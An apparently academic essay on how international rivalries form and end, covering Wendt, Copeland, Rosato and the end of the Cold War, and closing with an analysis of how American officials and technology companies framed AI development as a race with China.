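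### Opponents with nothing left to say

Politicians who doubt that a rival is an enemy can still voice that doubt, at least in a democracy. In *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007), Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson tried to explain why such politicians sometimes keep quiet about it. They proposed that rhetoric often works by coercion. Most scholars who thought that rhetoric mattered had assumed that it works by persuasion, but Krebs and Jackson doubted this, partly because nobody can observe whether a politician has changed his mind.

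In this model, one politician makes a claim, another opposes it, and the public watches. Suppose a senator says that the Soviet Union is bent on conquest and that the country therefore needs a new bomber. Her opponent can accept her description of the Soviet Union but argue that the bomber is a waste of money, or he can dispute the description itself. If the public would regard both replies as disloyal, he has no acceptable argument left, so he votes for the bomber without having changed his mind.

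American politicians had good reason to fear such charges. After the communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, Republicans accused the Truman administration of losing China, and several diplomats who knew the country well lost their careers. Lyndon Johnson later told his biographer Doris Kearns that he would have faced far worse attacks if he had lost Vietnam than Truman had faced over China. Johnson had an interest in spreading the blame for that war, so his account should be read with some caution, but it clearly describes a president who felt he could not argue.

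Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz applied the idea to the Iraq war in *Fixing the Meaning of 9/11* (2007). They argued that leading Democrats could not effectively oppose the invasion because they had already accepted President George W. Bush's description of a war on terror. Yet 126 of the 207 House Democrats who voted on the war in October 2002 voted against it. The constraint evidently affected some politicians more than others, and several Democrats who hoped to become president voted for the war.

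If hostile roles survive this way, many people may privately stop seeing the other side as an enemy long before anyone says so, and opinion could then change very fast once somebody speaks. A politician with a reputation for toughness has the best chance of going first. Nixon, for example, was a lifelong anticommunist when he went to China in 1972. But such a reputation doesn't always prevent accusations of being soft. When Reagan signed a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987, the conservative activist Howard Phillips called him a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda.

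### How a role can come undone

Wendt's 1992 article describes how a government might get out of a hostile role on purpose. He divided the process into four stages.

A hostile role starts to end when people in a state stop agreeing about who they are. In the Soviet case, people lost faith in Lenin's theory that capitalist and socialist states must come into conflict. Wendt gave three main reasons: the Soviet Union could not keep up with the West economically, technologically and militarily; its government was losing legitimacy at home; and the West had reassured it that nobody intended to invade. Only the reassurance clearly concerns how others treated the Soviet Union.

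Leaders can then examine their old ideas about themselves and their rival, and in particular ask what they have done to keep the conflict going. Wendt thought the most important thing about Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, was that he recognised that aggressive Soviet conduct had helped to sustain Western hostility.

New ideas in Moscow alone would not have ended the hostility, because Washington would have kept treating the Soviet Union as an enemy. A state that wants to change therefore has to treat its rival as if the rival had already changed too, which is a friendly use of altercasting. Wendt argued that it should do this through unilateral steps large enough to remove the rival's excuse for distrust.

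Finally, the rival has to respond in kind. If it accepts the concessions without making any of its own, the reformers are left exposed and will probably give up. If the two sides exchange concessions often enough, each may come to see the other's safety as part of its own.

Wendt added that a government will try this only if it has a reason to think of itself in a new way and if changing roles will not do it more harm than good. He admitted not knowing how much of the policy Gorbachev had planned, and proposed treating it as if it followed this pattern.

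In the 1999 book, Wendt named four conditions that make such a change more likely. States are interdependent when what happens to each depends on what the other chooses. They share a common fate when something threatens or benefits them as a group, as nuclear war would have threatened everybody. They are homogeneous when they resemble each other, for instance in how they are governed. Any of these three conditions can give states a reason to identify with each other, but Wendt thought none would do so without the fourth, self-restraint, because a state will not open itself to another that might absorb it. States can show restraint by obeying rules over a long period, through domestic institutions that limit what leaders can do, or by deliberately limiting their own options.

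These conditions fit the Cold War unevenly. The two countries were highly interdependent in nuclear weapons but hardly at all in trade. They were not very alike in 1987, when the Soviet Union still allowed only one political party. Gorbachev's restraint was the first condition to change and the one that changed most.

Realists doubt that any of this lasts. In a reply to Wendt, Davide Fiammenghi points out that Waltz never denied that peaceful states could stop playing power politics. Waltz only observed that they would all have to agree to stop and keep agreeing, which is hard.

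### From Moscow to Washington, 1985–1991

Soviet–American relations were hostile in the years just before Gorbachev took power. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in March 1983. In November, when American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on such weapons. Reagan wrote in his diary that month that the Soviets seemed so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody intended one. He gave a noticeably milder speech in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, so the American shift did not begin entirely as a response to Gorbachev.

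Gorbachev and his advisers called their approach "new thinking". In February 1986, Gorbachev told the Communist Party's congress that security between the two countries could only be mutual. Some of these ideas had come from abroad. Arbatov had sat on an international commission, led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, that argued in 1982 for "common security" between East and West.

| When | Soviet step | American reaction |
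|---|---|---|
| August 1985 | Stops testing nuclear weapons | The administration calls it propaganda and goes on testing |
| December 1987 | Signs the treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Reagan signs too, and the Senate approves by 93 to 5 in May 1988 |
| December 1988 | Announces large cuts in its army | The incoming Bush administration remains suspicious and orders a policy review |
| Late 1989 | Lets the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall | President George H. W. Bush offers to ease trade restrictions |
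| November 1990 | Signs a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe | NATO and Warsaw Pact members jointly declare that they are no longer adversaries |

The 1987 treaty abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. The Soviet government also let American inspectors into its missile sites, which earlier Soviet leaders had always refused to do. When a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan in May 1988 about having called the Soviet Union an evil empire, he replied that he had been talking about another time.

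On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men within two years, without asking for anything in return. He would withdraw 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, including bridge-building and assault units that an army needs to attack. Withdrawing these units should have reassured the West more than the number of soldiers did, because Western planners most feared these units in a surprise attack.

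It did not immediately convince the new administration. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, said publicly that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev wanted to make trouble within the Western alliance. Mitzen takes such doubts as evidence for her view. She argues that the United States did not have to accept Soviet actions as those of a security-seeking state, and that the conflict would have continued if it had gone on seeing them as tricks. Following the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, she adds that the Americans moved towards accepting them only after others had begun to.

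Mitzen concludes that American recognition made the Soviet Union a security-seeking state. This is reasonable if she means its role, since a role requires two parties. It is much less convincing as a claim about what Soviet leaders wanted, because the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, while US officials were still deciding whether Soviet intentions had changed.

In Moscow in August 1990, the American secretary of state James Baker and his Soviet counterpart Eduard Shevardnadze jointly condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Wendt wrote that the Cold War consisted of shared knowledge and was over once the great powers stopped acting on it. By that standard it had ended by the close of 1990, but the standard doesn't explain why the two governments stopped acting on that knowledge.

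### Decline, signals or new aims

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth gave the leading materialist answer in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000/01). Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s. The military took perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output, against about 6 per cent in the United States, and the allies in Eastern Europe cost more to support than they were worth. Western companies were spreading research and production across borders, in networks that the Soviet Union could not join while it remained the West's enemy. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that these pressures made retrenchment very attractive, and that much of the new thinking was a response to them.

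If they are right, Soviet leaders should have talked about costs in private, and officials who disliked the new ideas should have accepted the cuts anyway. There is good evidence of both. In October 1986, Gorbachev warned the Politburo, the party's top committee, that the country would lose another round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. Many conservative officials and officers went along with the cuts, at least for a time, because they had no better plan.

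But the economy had been in trouble for a decade before Soviet policy changed, and it changed soon after a new leader took power. Robert English replied to Brooks and Wohlforth in 2002 that reformist ideas had been growing among Soviet intellectuals since long before the crisis, and that a different leader could have responded to decline differently. North Korea's economy collapsed in the 1990s, yet its government stayed hostile to its rivals and built nuclear weapons. Decline also explains Moscow's wish to save money better than its decision to keep Soviet troops in their barracks in 1989. Brooks and Wohlforth can answer that a crackdown would have cut off Western credit and trade when the country badly needed both. That is a strong reply, though earlier Soviet leaders had sacrificed a great deal to keep Eastern Europe.

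Andrew Kydd focused on why the Americans came to believe Gorbachev. He read the concessions as costly signals that a security-seeking Soviet Union could send but a greedy one could not. In an illustration with invented numbers, Americans in 1985 put the chance that the Soviet Union was security-seeking at 0.20. Such a state is 1.2 times as likely as a greedy one to stop nuclear tests, twice as likely to sign the missile treaty, four times as likely to announce the troop cuts, and ten times as likely to give up Eastern Europe. By Bayes' rule, the estimate rises to 0.23 after the test ban, 0.38 after the treaty, 0.71 after the troop cuts, and 0.96 after the loss of Eastern Europe. What happened was close to this pattern. The test ban impressed almost nobody in Washington, the treaty impressed some, and the loss of Eastern Europe impressed nearly everyone.

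This also counts against the idea that the United States was rigidly attached to its rivalry. The Bush administration was slow and suspicious, but it debated what the Soviet Union wanted and changed its mind within a year. Mitzen expected that states would seldom escape a long conflict by rational learning, but the United States seems to have done so here.

Kydd's account doesn't explain where the Soviet type came from. A costly signal shows what a state wants at the time of the signal. The signals of 1988 would have looked the same whether the Soviet Union had wanted only safety since Stalin's death or had changed its aims in 1985. Only private Soviet records could settle which was true. Records showing that Leonid Brezhnev's Politburo wanted only safety but failed to find a way to signal it would support the view that an existing type was revealed. Records of leaders giving up goals they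 had really held would support Wendt.

It is fair to say that Gorbachev's circle came to want different things, as well as being unable to afford the old ones. They dropped the idea of a worldwide class struggle, by which Soviet leaders had defined their state's purpose for 70 years, and kept making concessions that their generals thought unnecessary. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, had helped to draft disarmament plans, but he left his post as Gorbachev announced the cuts of December 1988.

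It is much harder to show that American treatment caused the change. The Soviet leadership became more conciliatory a few years after the harshest American policy in two decades, which does not fit the view that hostile treatment simply produces hostile aims. Some conservatives conclude that Reagan's pressure worked. But the Soviets first responded to that pressure with fear and by walking out of arms talks, and they returned after Reagan had softened his tone. Neither sequence proves much, because Gorbachev rose to power at nearly the same time, and his rise had its own causes, including the deaths of three elderly leaders in under three years.

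Wendt's last stage does not fit the record very well either. If reformers need a response to keep going, Gorbachev should have hesitated in the first half of 1989, when Washington was reviewing its policy and offering very little. Instead, he let Poland's communists lose an election that June. Western Europe may have given him enough encouragement. Margaret Thatcher had said in 1984 that she could do business with him, and huge crowds cheered him in West Germany in June 1989.

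Wendt also had the Soviet Union in mind when he worked out his four stages, so their rough match with its history supports them only weakly. A rivalry that ended after he published them would be a better test.

Not everyone in the Soviet leadership had accepted the new role. In August 1991, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and several other senior officials tried to seize power, and Akhromeyev offered them his help. The coup collapsed in three days. The Soviet Union dissolved four months later, so no one found out whether its new aims would have survived a leader who did not share them.

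## Whether intentions that can change can be trusted

By the end of 1990 most American officials trusted Gorbachev, but they could not know who would come after him, as the attempted coup of August 1991 showed. Copeland (2000) argued in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* that leaders always face such doubts and that Wendt's theory does not address them. If two states can become friends by treating each other differently, they can presumably also become enemies later.

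In his 1999 book, Wendt had claimed that realists quietly assume some states want to change the existing order by force. Copeland, a realist himself, replied that they need no such assumption, because doubt about what others want can be enough to make peaceful states fight. His essay later became the opening chapter of *Constructivism and International Relations* (2005), a collection of essays by Wendt's critics with a reply from Wendt. The argument runs roughly like this:

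Premise 1: A state cannot be sure whether another state's present aims are peaceful.

Premise 2: A state with aggressive aims has good reason to hide them.

Premise 3: A state that really is peaceful may become aggressive later, for domestic reasons that outsiders can do little about.

Premise 4: A state that has lost power in the meantime may then be unable to defend itself.

Conclusion: Even states that want only safety must watch their relative power, and will sometimes compete or fight to keep it.

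Premise 2 matters most when a state is growing. A state that expects to be much stronger in ten years loses little by being agreeable until then, so its neighbours learn least from its good behaviour when they most want to know its intentions. Copeland criticized Wendt for not discussing deception, and argued that Wendt's three degrees of internalization make the problem worse. A state that keeps the peace only under coercion or out of self-interest looks just like one whose people think conquest is wrong, but it may break the peace when its circumstances change.

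Copeland's sharpest point is premise 3. Wendt had left domestic politics out of his theory, but other constructivists who study it had shown that a state's identity can change for reasons unconnected with its neighbours. If people within B keep remaking its identity, A can infer rather little from B's peacefulness today about what B will be like in 20 years. Copeland called this an "ironic dilemma" for Wendt, because a realist who believed in fixed types could at least hope to identify a peaceful state and stop worrying about it.

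States have sometimes changed course quickly. Fiammenghi mentions that France helped to mediate the peace of Belgrade in 1739 and soon afterwards threatened Austria's existence in the War of the Austrian Succession. Cardinal Fleury was France's chief minister throughout, but the emperor had died in 1740 and left his lands to his daughter, Maria Theresa, whose enemies thought her weak. France's plans changed, though some Frenchmen had wanted to weaken Austria for generations. Copeland's argument holds in either case, because Austria was in danger whether France had a new aim or a new opportunity to pursue an old one.

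German leaders in 1914 show how premise 4 can matter. According to the diary of his assistant Kurt Riezler, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg brooded that July over Russia's growth. Copeland made this fear of decline central to his explanation of the First World War in *The Origins of Major War*, also published in 2000. Historians still dispute the diary's reliability and how much the fear of Russia affected the decision for war.

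### How much of the change comes from abroad

Suppose A somehow knows for certain that B is peaceful today. In any given year there is a 3 per cent chance (an invented number) that B turns aggressive and stays that way. The chance that B is still peaceful after n years is then:

0.97ⁿ

The probability that B remains non-aggressive is about 0.74 after 10 years and 0.54 after 20. So even if A knows B's present aims perfectly, it has about a one in four chance of facing an aggressive B within a decade. That chance would be zero if B's character were fixed.

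Intentions can also change for the better. If aggressive states have the same 3 per cent chance each year of turning peaceful as peaceful states have of turning aggressive, a state that is aggressive today has a 23 per cent chance of being peaceful in ten years. Copeland worries much more about friends turning hostile than about enemies turning peaceful. He has reason to, since a state can usually survive failing to notice that an enemy has turned friendly.

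The argument also depends on A having little influence over the 3 per cent. Copeland includes this condition, arguing that leaders must think about a rival's future ability to attack if diplomacy can do little to change its character. Constructivists think that A's conduct affects the number. Suppose restraint lowers it to 1 per cent and arming raises it to 6. The chance that B has become aggressive after ten years is then about 10 per cent if A holds back and 46 per cent if A arms. Arming makes the future A fears more likely, though it also leaves A better prepared for it. If A's conduct has no effect on B, arming only costs money and provides some protection.

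Wendt himself attributed much of foreign policy to domestic politics, so much of the risk must lie beyond A's influence. Copeland therefore probably has the stronger argument in most cases. The exceptions would be pairs of states that strongly affect each other's domestic politics.

### Rosato on present and future plans

Rosato distinguishes a state's present intentions, its current plan of action, from its future intentions, the plans it will have after reconsidering the current one. He doubts that rivals can learn much about either. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie if asked.

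Rosato's 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, extends the argument. Governments almost never get firsthand information about a rival's plans and have to rely on poor secondhand clues. In a chapter called *Against Optimism*, Rosato rejects the idea that many weak clues add up to a strong one. Independent clues would add up, but if one office in B writes the speeches, arranges the visits and drafts the treaties, five friendly gestures may be little better evidence than one. He also denies that a state's present intentions are a reliable guide to its future ones, which is Copeland's premise 3 again.

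Rosato then examines periods when great powers supposedly trusted each other, including Germany and Russia under Bismarck, Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906, and the last years of the Cold War. He concludes that in every case the governments were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and therefore competed for security.

The British and American case seems the hardest for him. In December 1895, President Grover Cleveland came close to threatening war over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. Britain accepted arbitration, and by 1906 it had withdrawn its last garrisons from Canada. A realist can say that Britain could not have won a war in North America and needed its ships nearer home, where Germany was building a fleet. This is a good explanation of why Britain gave way, but Britain was not obviously competing with the United States when it withdrew its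 soldiers from next door to a stronger country.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, replied to Rosato's article. All four had already published theories in which states can learn a good deal about each other. Charles Glaser had argued in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) that a state should weigh the danger of trusting too much against the danger of frightening a rival that means no harm, and that it can show its motives by buying defensive weapons, provided these differ from offensive ones. Andrew Kydd had argued in 1997 that democracies reveal their motives because they debate foreign policy in public.

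Mark Haas argues that how much leaders feel threatened by another state depends largely on how far its ideology differs from their own. John Owen studied the Venezuela crisis and argued that liberals in Britain and the United States pressed for peace because they saw each other's country as a fellow liberal state.

Haas and Owen explain why leaders feel confident, but a confident leader can still be wrong. Rosato could accept that British liberals trusted American ones and reply that they were lucky. Glaser's view is harder for him to answer because it does not require confidence. In the arms race described earlier, Ego did better by standing down whenever the chance that Alter was greedy fell below one third. Rosato therefore needs to show that doubts usually stay above some such level, not just that they never disappear.

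### A slogan that realists could accept

Fiammenghi has a different objection, that "anarchy is what states make of it" is either trivial or wrong. It is trivial if it means that states can change or that international politics is a human activity rather than a force of nature, both of which Waltz knew.

Fiammenghi thinks Wendt's slogan is wrong if it means that states share norms that make them peaceful or warlike. In his view, Wendt confuses shared knowledge with shared norms. In May 1940, Belgian and German officials all knew that their countries were enemies, but Belgium did not adopt a norm of conquest, since it was only defending itself.

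Fiammenghi also lists events that fit badly with Wendt's claim that a culture of rivals who respect each other's existence began in 1648, including the wars of Louis XIV, the partitions of Poland and two world wars. Wendt had treated the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War as temporary regressions that started when a powerful state had an internal revolution and rejected the common rules. This helps Copeland's case considerably, because Wendt himself traced the change to domestic politics in the two cases where a great power came closest to conquering Europe.

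The charge of triviality is weaker against the claim that how one state treats another changes what the other wants. Realists agree that aims change, but they usually leave the causes out of their theories, so identifying one would add something. Fiammenghi doubts that there is much to add, because he thinks states do not typically form their domestic identities by dealing with each other. This is a disagreement about facts, and Copeland noted that Wendt had offered little evidence for his side. The wars Fiammenghi cites mostly count against the separate claim about shared cultures.

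### From what is possible to what is likely

Wendt agreed with realists in 1995 that states are uncertain about each other's intentions, but he denied that they must therefore assume the worst. His 1992 article imagined aliens arriving on Earth. If they came in a thousand ships and destroyed New York, people would treat them as a threat. If they came in a single ship and appeared to say that they meant no harm, people would stay alert but probably try to reassure them. An attack is possible in both cases, but people respond to how likely they think it is, which they judge mainly by what the aliens do. Wendt added that ordinary society would be impossible if everyone acted on the worst that might happen.

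States with a long shared history have much more evidence of each other's intentions. The political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues argued in 1957 that some groups of countries, such as the Scandinavian ones, had come to expect, with good reason, that they would settle their disputes without fighting. Officials in Oslo can judge Sweden's intentions from decades of common practice, open borders and routine meetings, even though they can't observe those intentions directly.

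Constructivists also regard worst-case thinking as a habit of particular people, which needs explaining like any other. In 1930 the American armed services completed War Plan Red, a plan for war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada. Planning for such wars was the officers' job, but the United States and Canada left their long border almost undefended. Constructivists want to explain why a planner's worst cases become national policy towards one country but not another. A realist might reply that Canada could neither threaten the United States nor stop it. That is a fair explanation for these two countries, but less so for Norway and Sweden, which are closer in strength.

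Wendt's reply refutes the claim that uncertainty by itself forces states to compete. Copeland's worry remains, because shared practices make conduct predictable only while they last. Even a small chance of a terrible loss can also justify some precautions, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Much therefore depends on whether a state can take precautions without frightening its neighbour.

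### Four things that scholars call uncertainty

The two sides also use the word "uncertainty" differently. In *Uncertain about Uncertainty* (2007), Brian Rathbun found four meanings of the word in international relations. The table applies each meaning to a case where B doubles its military budget.

| Uncertainty as | Who uses it this way | A's problem | What A relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Realists | B might attack, and nobody would have to help A | Its own power |
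| Ignorance | Signalling theorists | B knows why it doubled the budget and A does not | Costly signals, inspectors and spies |
| Confusion | Scholars who draw on psychology | A has more reports about B than its officials can make sense of | Existing beliefs and rules of thumb |
| Indeterminacy | Constructivists | The budget has no settled meaning apart from how the two states interpret it | Shared norms and identities |

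Copeland reasons from ignorance to fear, a step that needs an argument because ignorance can also lead a state to cooperate. David Edelstein argued in *Over the Horizon* (2017) that leaders who care mostly about the next few years often cooperate with a rising power and leave the long-term danger to their successors. Uncertainty makes this easier, since nobody can prove that the danger is real.

Constructivists sometimes respond to a question about fear by saying that meanings aren't fixed. If an official in country A has to set this year's defence budget, it won't help her much to hear that the meaning of country B's weapons depends on how the two countries interpret them.

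In *Knowing the Unknown Unknowns* (2011), Jennifer Mitzen and the realist Randall Schweller questioned whether leaders feel uncertain. They described misplaced certainty, in which leaders are confident without good grounds that they know a rival's intentions or capabilities, and stay confident when the evidence goes against them. Before the Iraq war of 2003, American officials were sure that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. Saddam's captured aides said he was sure the Americans would not march on Baghdad.

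If Mitzen and Schweller are right, misplaced certainty causes some of the conflicts that realists attribute to uncertainty. As Riezler recorded him, Bethmann Hollweg sounded sure of what Russia would do with its strength. A realist could reply that uncertainty still starts the process, since anxious people settle on firm beliefs because they cannot stand doubt. Misplaced certainty can also make a state too trusting. In June 1941, Stalin dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade. Realist advice to keep doubting would have helped him, and it might have helped the Americans in 2003.

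### Plans that nobody has made yet

In *What China Will Want* (2007), Jeffrey Legro argued that a rising power's future intentions depend on its leaders' ideas about international society, mainly whether to join it, keep apart from it or overturn it. They also depend on whether events bear out those ideas. He thought that scholars who expected China to demand more as it grew stronger were too confident, as were those who expected trade to make it content.

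When a government adopts such an idea, people come to expect certain results from it. As long as the results roughly match those expectations, few people listen to critics. If the results are badly disappointing, critics have a chance to replace the idea, but they also need a rival idea that enough people already support. Otherwise the old idea tends to come back.

Japan, for example, changed its intentions twice. Its rulers had kept the country largely closed for two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853 and showed that isolation no longer protected it. After 1868 new leaders set out to join the international order and copied its most successful members. In the 1930s the Depression and foreign tariffs discredited that policy, and army officers who wanted to overturn the order prevailed. Foreigners influenced both changes, but the effect depended on what the Japanese had been led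 to expect and on who had an alternative ready.

China's leaders had promised since 1978 that joining the world economy would bring growth and protect the country's independence. Legro reasoned that a long slump, or foreign interference in matters such as Taiwan, could discredit this policy. His theory is better for identifying when a state's aims may change than for predicting the new aims, and it includes no threshold for how large the disappointment must be. Still, it seems about right to treat outsiders' behavior toward a state as one influence on its aims, but not the whole explanation, as his theory does.

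The constructivist account suggests that some of the intentions foreign governments look for do not exist yet. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* makes this point about the Chinese Communist Party's long-range goals. Senior officials may not know exactly what they want to achieve, and they have probably not set precise goals for dates beyond the current five-year plan.

A spy could discover an intention that B is hiding, or one that may later change, though the latter might be out of date in a few years. If B's leaders have not yet decided what to do, there is no intention to discover. Rosato is most convincing about hidden intentions, and Copeland about those that may change. Constructivists have most to offer when B is undecided, because A's conduct is one of the things B's leaders will consider when they decide. This need not reassure A, since B may decide to attack. But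 if A's officials assume B is hiding its intentions whenever they don't know them, they will treat B as though it had already decided.

In the early 1990s Deng Xiaoping left his successors a list of maxims. Foreigners best remember his advice to hide China's capabilities and bide its time, and the next maxim says only that China should still do something. Readers of Chinese strategy can easily mistake the advice to hide and bide for proof of a secret plan, and many have.

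## How the United States came to describe AI as a race with China

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race to China date from that year, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Whether such talk could help make an enemy of China depends partly on what Americans say about China, and on whether it was already true when they said it.

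### Five claims in one word

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes what Washington usually means by "race." In this view, the United States is in a decisive race with China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly any mental task at least as well as a person. Washington's view is also that whoever builds AGI first wins a permanent advantage, and that the only sensible policy is to go as fast as possible while denying China chips. This view contains five claims, and each gives both countries a role.

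| Claim | Role for China | Role for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| There are two contestants | The only rival that counts | The other runner, with its allies as supporters |
| There is a finish line | A state that wants the same prize | A state that must get there first |
| The winner gains lasting dominance | A possible future master | A future master or a future subject |
| China is already running | The side that will not stop | A country responding to somebody else |
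| Caution means losing | A state that would exploit any pause | A country that cannot afford to slow down |

The first two claims describe rivals in Wendt's sense, who compete but accept each other's right to exist. The claim about lasting dominance comes close to describing what Wendt calls an enemy, because if the winner will control the loser for good, a state that tries to win is trying to end the other's independence. This applies to both countries, so an official in Beijing who believes the claim and hears Americans promise to win can conclude that the United States is trying to end China's independence.

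The last two claims imply that China is responsible for the contest and is the greedy type in the signalling models. This removes the need to ask whether China is acting only out of fear.

Much of the argument's force comes from the idea of lasting dominance. In the earlier arms-race table, Ego lost 2 if it held back while Alter armed, and holding back was better only if the chance of this was below one third. If the loss is L instead of 2, Ego should hold back only if:

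p < 1 / (1 + L)

With a loss of 99, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. So someone who thinks losing would be permanent and terrible can still want to race even if they believe China is very probably harmless.

But racing may be dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues argue that the other side might win, that a race might start a war, and that people might lose control of machines far more intelligent than they are. Suppose that Ego loses 98, instead of nothing, when both sides race. Holding back is then better if:

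4(1 − p) − 99p > 3(1 − p) − 98p, that is, if p < 1/2

People who say that caution means losing to China seldom compare the harm of losing with the harm of racing, though their claim depends on that comparison.

### From strategic competitor to Manhattan Project

The first Trump administration's National Security Strategy, published in December 2017, called China a "strategic competitor", and both parties soon used the phrase. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the term "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in Wired and distinguishes it from milder terms such as "AI race" and "AI competition". Talk of a cold war or an arms race securitizes AI, in Wæver's sense, and adds military imagery.

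In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that China's progress should concern all Americans. It recommended increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

AGI became a common finish line for the race in Washington only after ChatGPT's release. According to Transformer, people there adopted the ideas that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would keep a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined these ideas in a widely read 2024 essay, in which he wrote that the free world's survival was at stake.

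That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and it called for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a top defence-priority rating for the goods the project would need. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report.

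The commissioners' findings were more measured than this recommendation. They judged the two countries about even across emerging technologies, but in AI they found the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and models. They listed Chinese work on drones, military decision-making and "cognitive warfare", but their main findings on AI did not include a Chinese project to build AGI. They observed that China's leaders wanted the country to make its own technology partly because they saw the world as increasingly hostile, but did not ask how those leaders would view an American Manhattan Project.

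Americans usually compare AI to the space race, which the Soviet Union lost while keeping its independence. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, built an atomic bomb during a war, largely because scientists feared that Germany was building one. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg read captured papers and found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued. If China is not racing to AGI, an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project could also start from a mistaken belief about a rival and continue after the mistake was discovered.

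### Competitors, adversaries and a moving finish line

The framing survived a change of president. In his farewell address on 15 January 2025, Joe Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Days later Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites these remarks as examples of a framing that both parties share.

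*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published that July under the title "Winning the Race", begins by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its introduction recalls the space race and refers to opponents as "competitors" without naming China. On the plan's official summary page, the White House promised to stop "adversaries" from free-riding on American innovation, and one of the listed policies is to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in a statement quoted in Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*.

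By then the stated goal of the race had changed. Several of Trump's advisers did not believe that AGI was close, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology instead of China's. A contest for customers gives much less support to the claim of lasting dominance, because a company can lose customers one year and win them back the next. The administration still kept the word "dominance".

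The wording has also become more hostile, though not steadily, and its hostility seems to depend more on the speaker than on the year. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators about a competitive threat from Chinese companies. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, has said that either "we own AI" or America's adversaries will. In December 2025 Chhabra (2025), a former Biden official, told the Senate that the Chinese Communist Party wanted "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies. Karp and Chhabra describe something close to what Wendt calls an enemy. Yet Trump's boast in September 2026 that "[w]e are leading China, and all others" makes China sound like the strongest of the countries behind the United States.

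### What the promoters stood to gain

Transformer's article draws on an unpublished April 2026 study that traced what technology companies asked for when they talked about China. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the study with three co-authors, one of whom also wrote the article.

Many of those who warned about China wanted fewer rules. Zuckerberg gave his warning while Congress was questioning him about the misuse of Facebook users' data. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website carrying the claim that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan, and cited it in support of every proposal, including freer use of copyrighted material. Others sold to the military. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and won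 contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Soon after his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China falls behind. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. At least one of them is probably wrong about how to win, but it may sincerely believe its argument even if it profits from it.

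All this shows that the promoters stood to gain from the framing, but they may still have believed it. An executive would invoke the race if it brought in contracts, whether or not they believed in it, so the speech is no more informative than the chip restriction in the earlier Bayesian example. Better evidence of disbelief would be a private remark that contradicted the public one, or a claim that proved false when checked.

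The closest case concerns Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to the New Yorker, he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim about China as a sales pitch, which is damaging but is one official's opinion. Some observers cited by He and Heeks also find it odd that Schmidt warned Washington about China while looking for investments in Chinese AI. It is odd, but people do invest in countries they consider dangerous.

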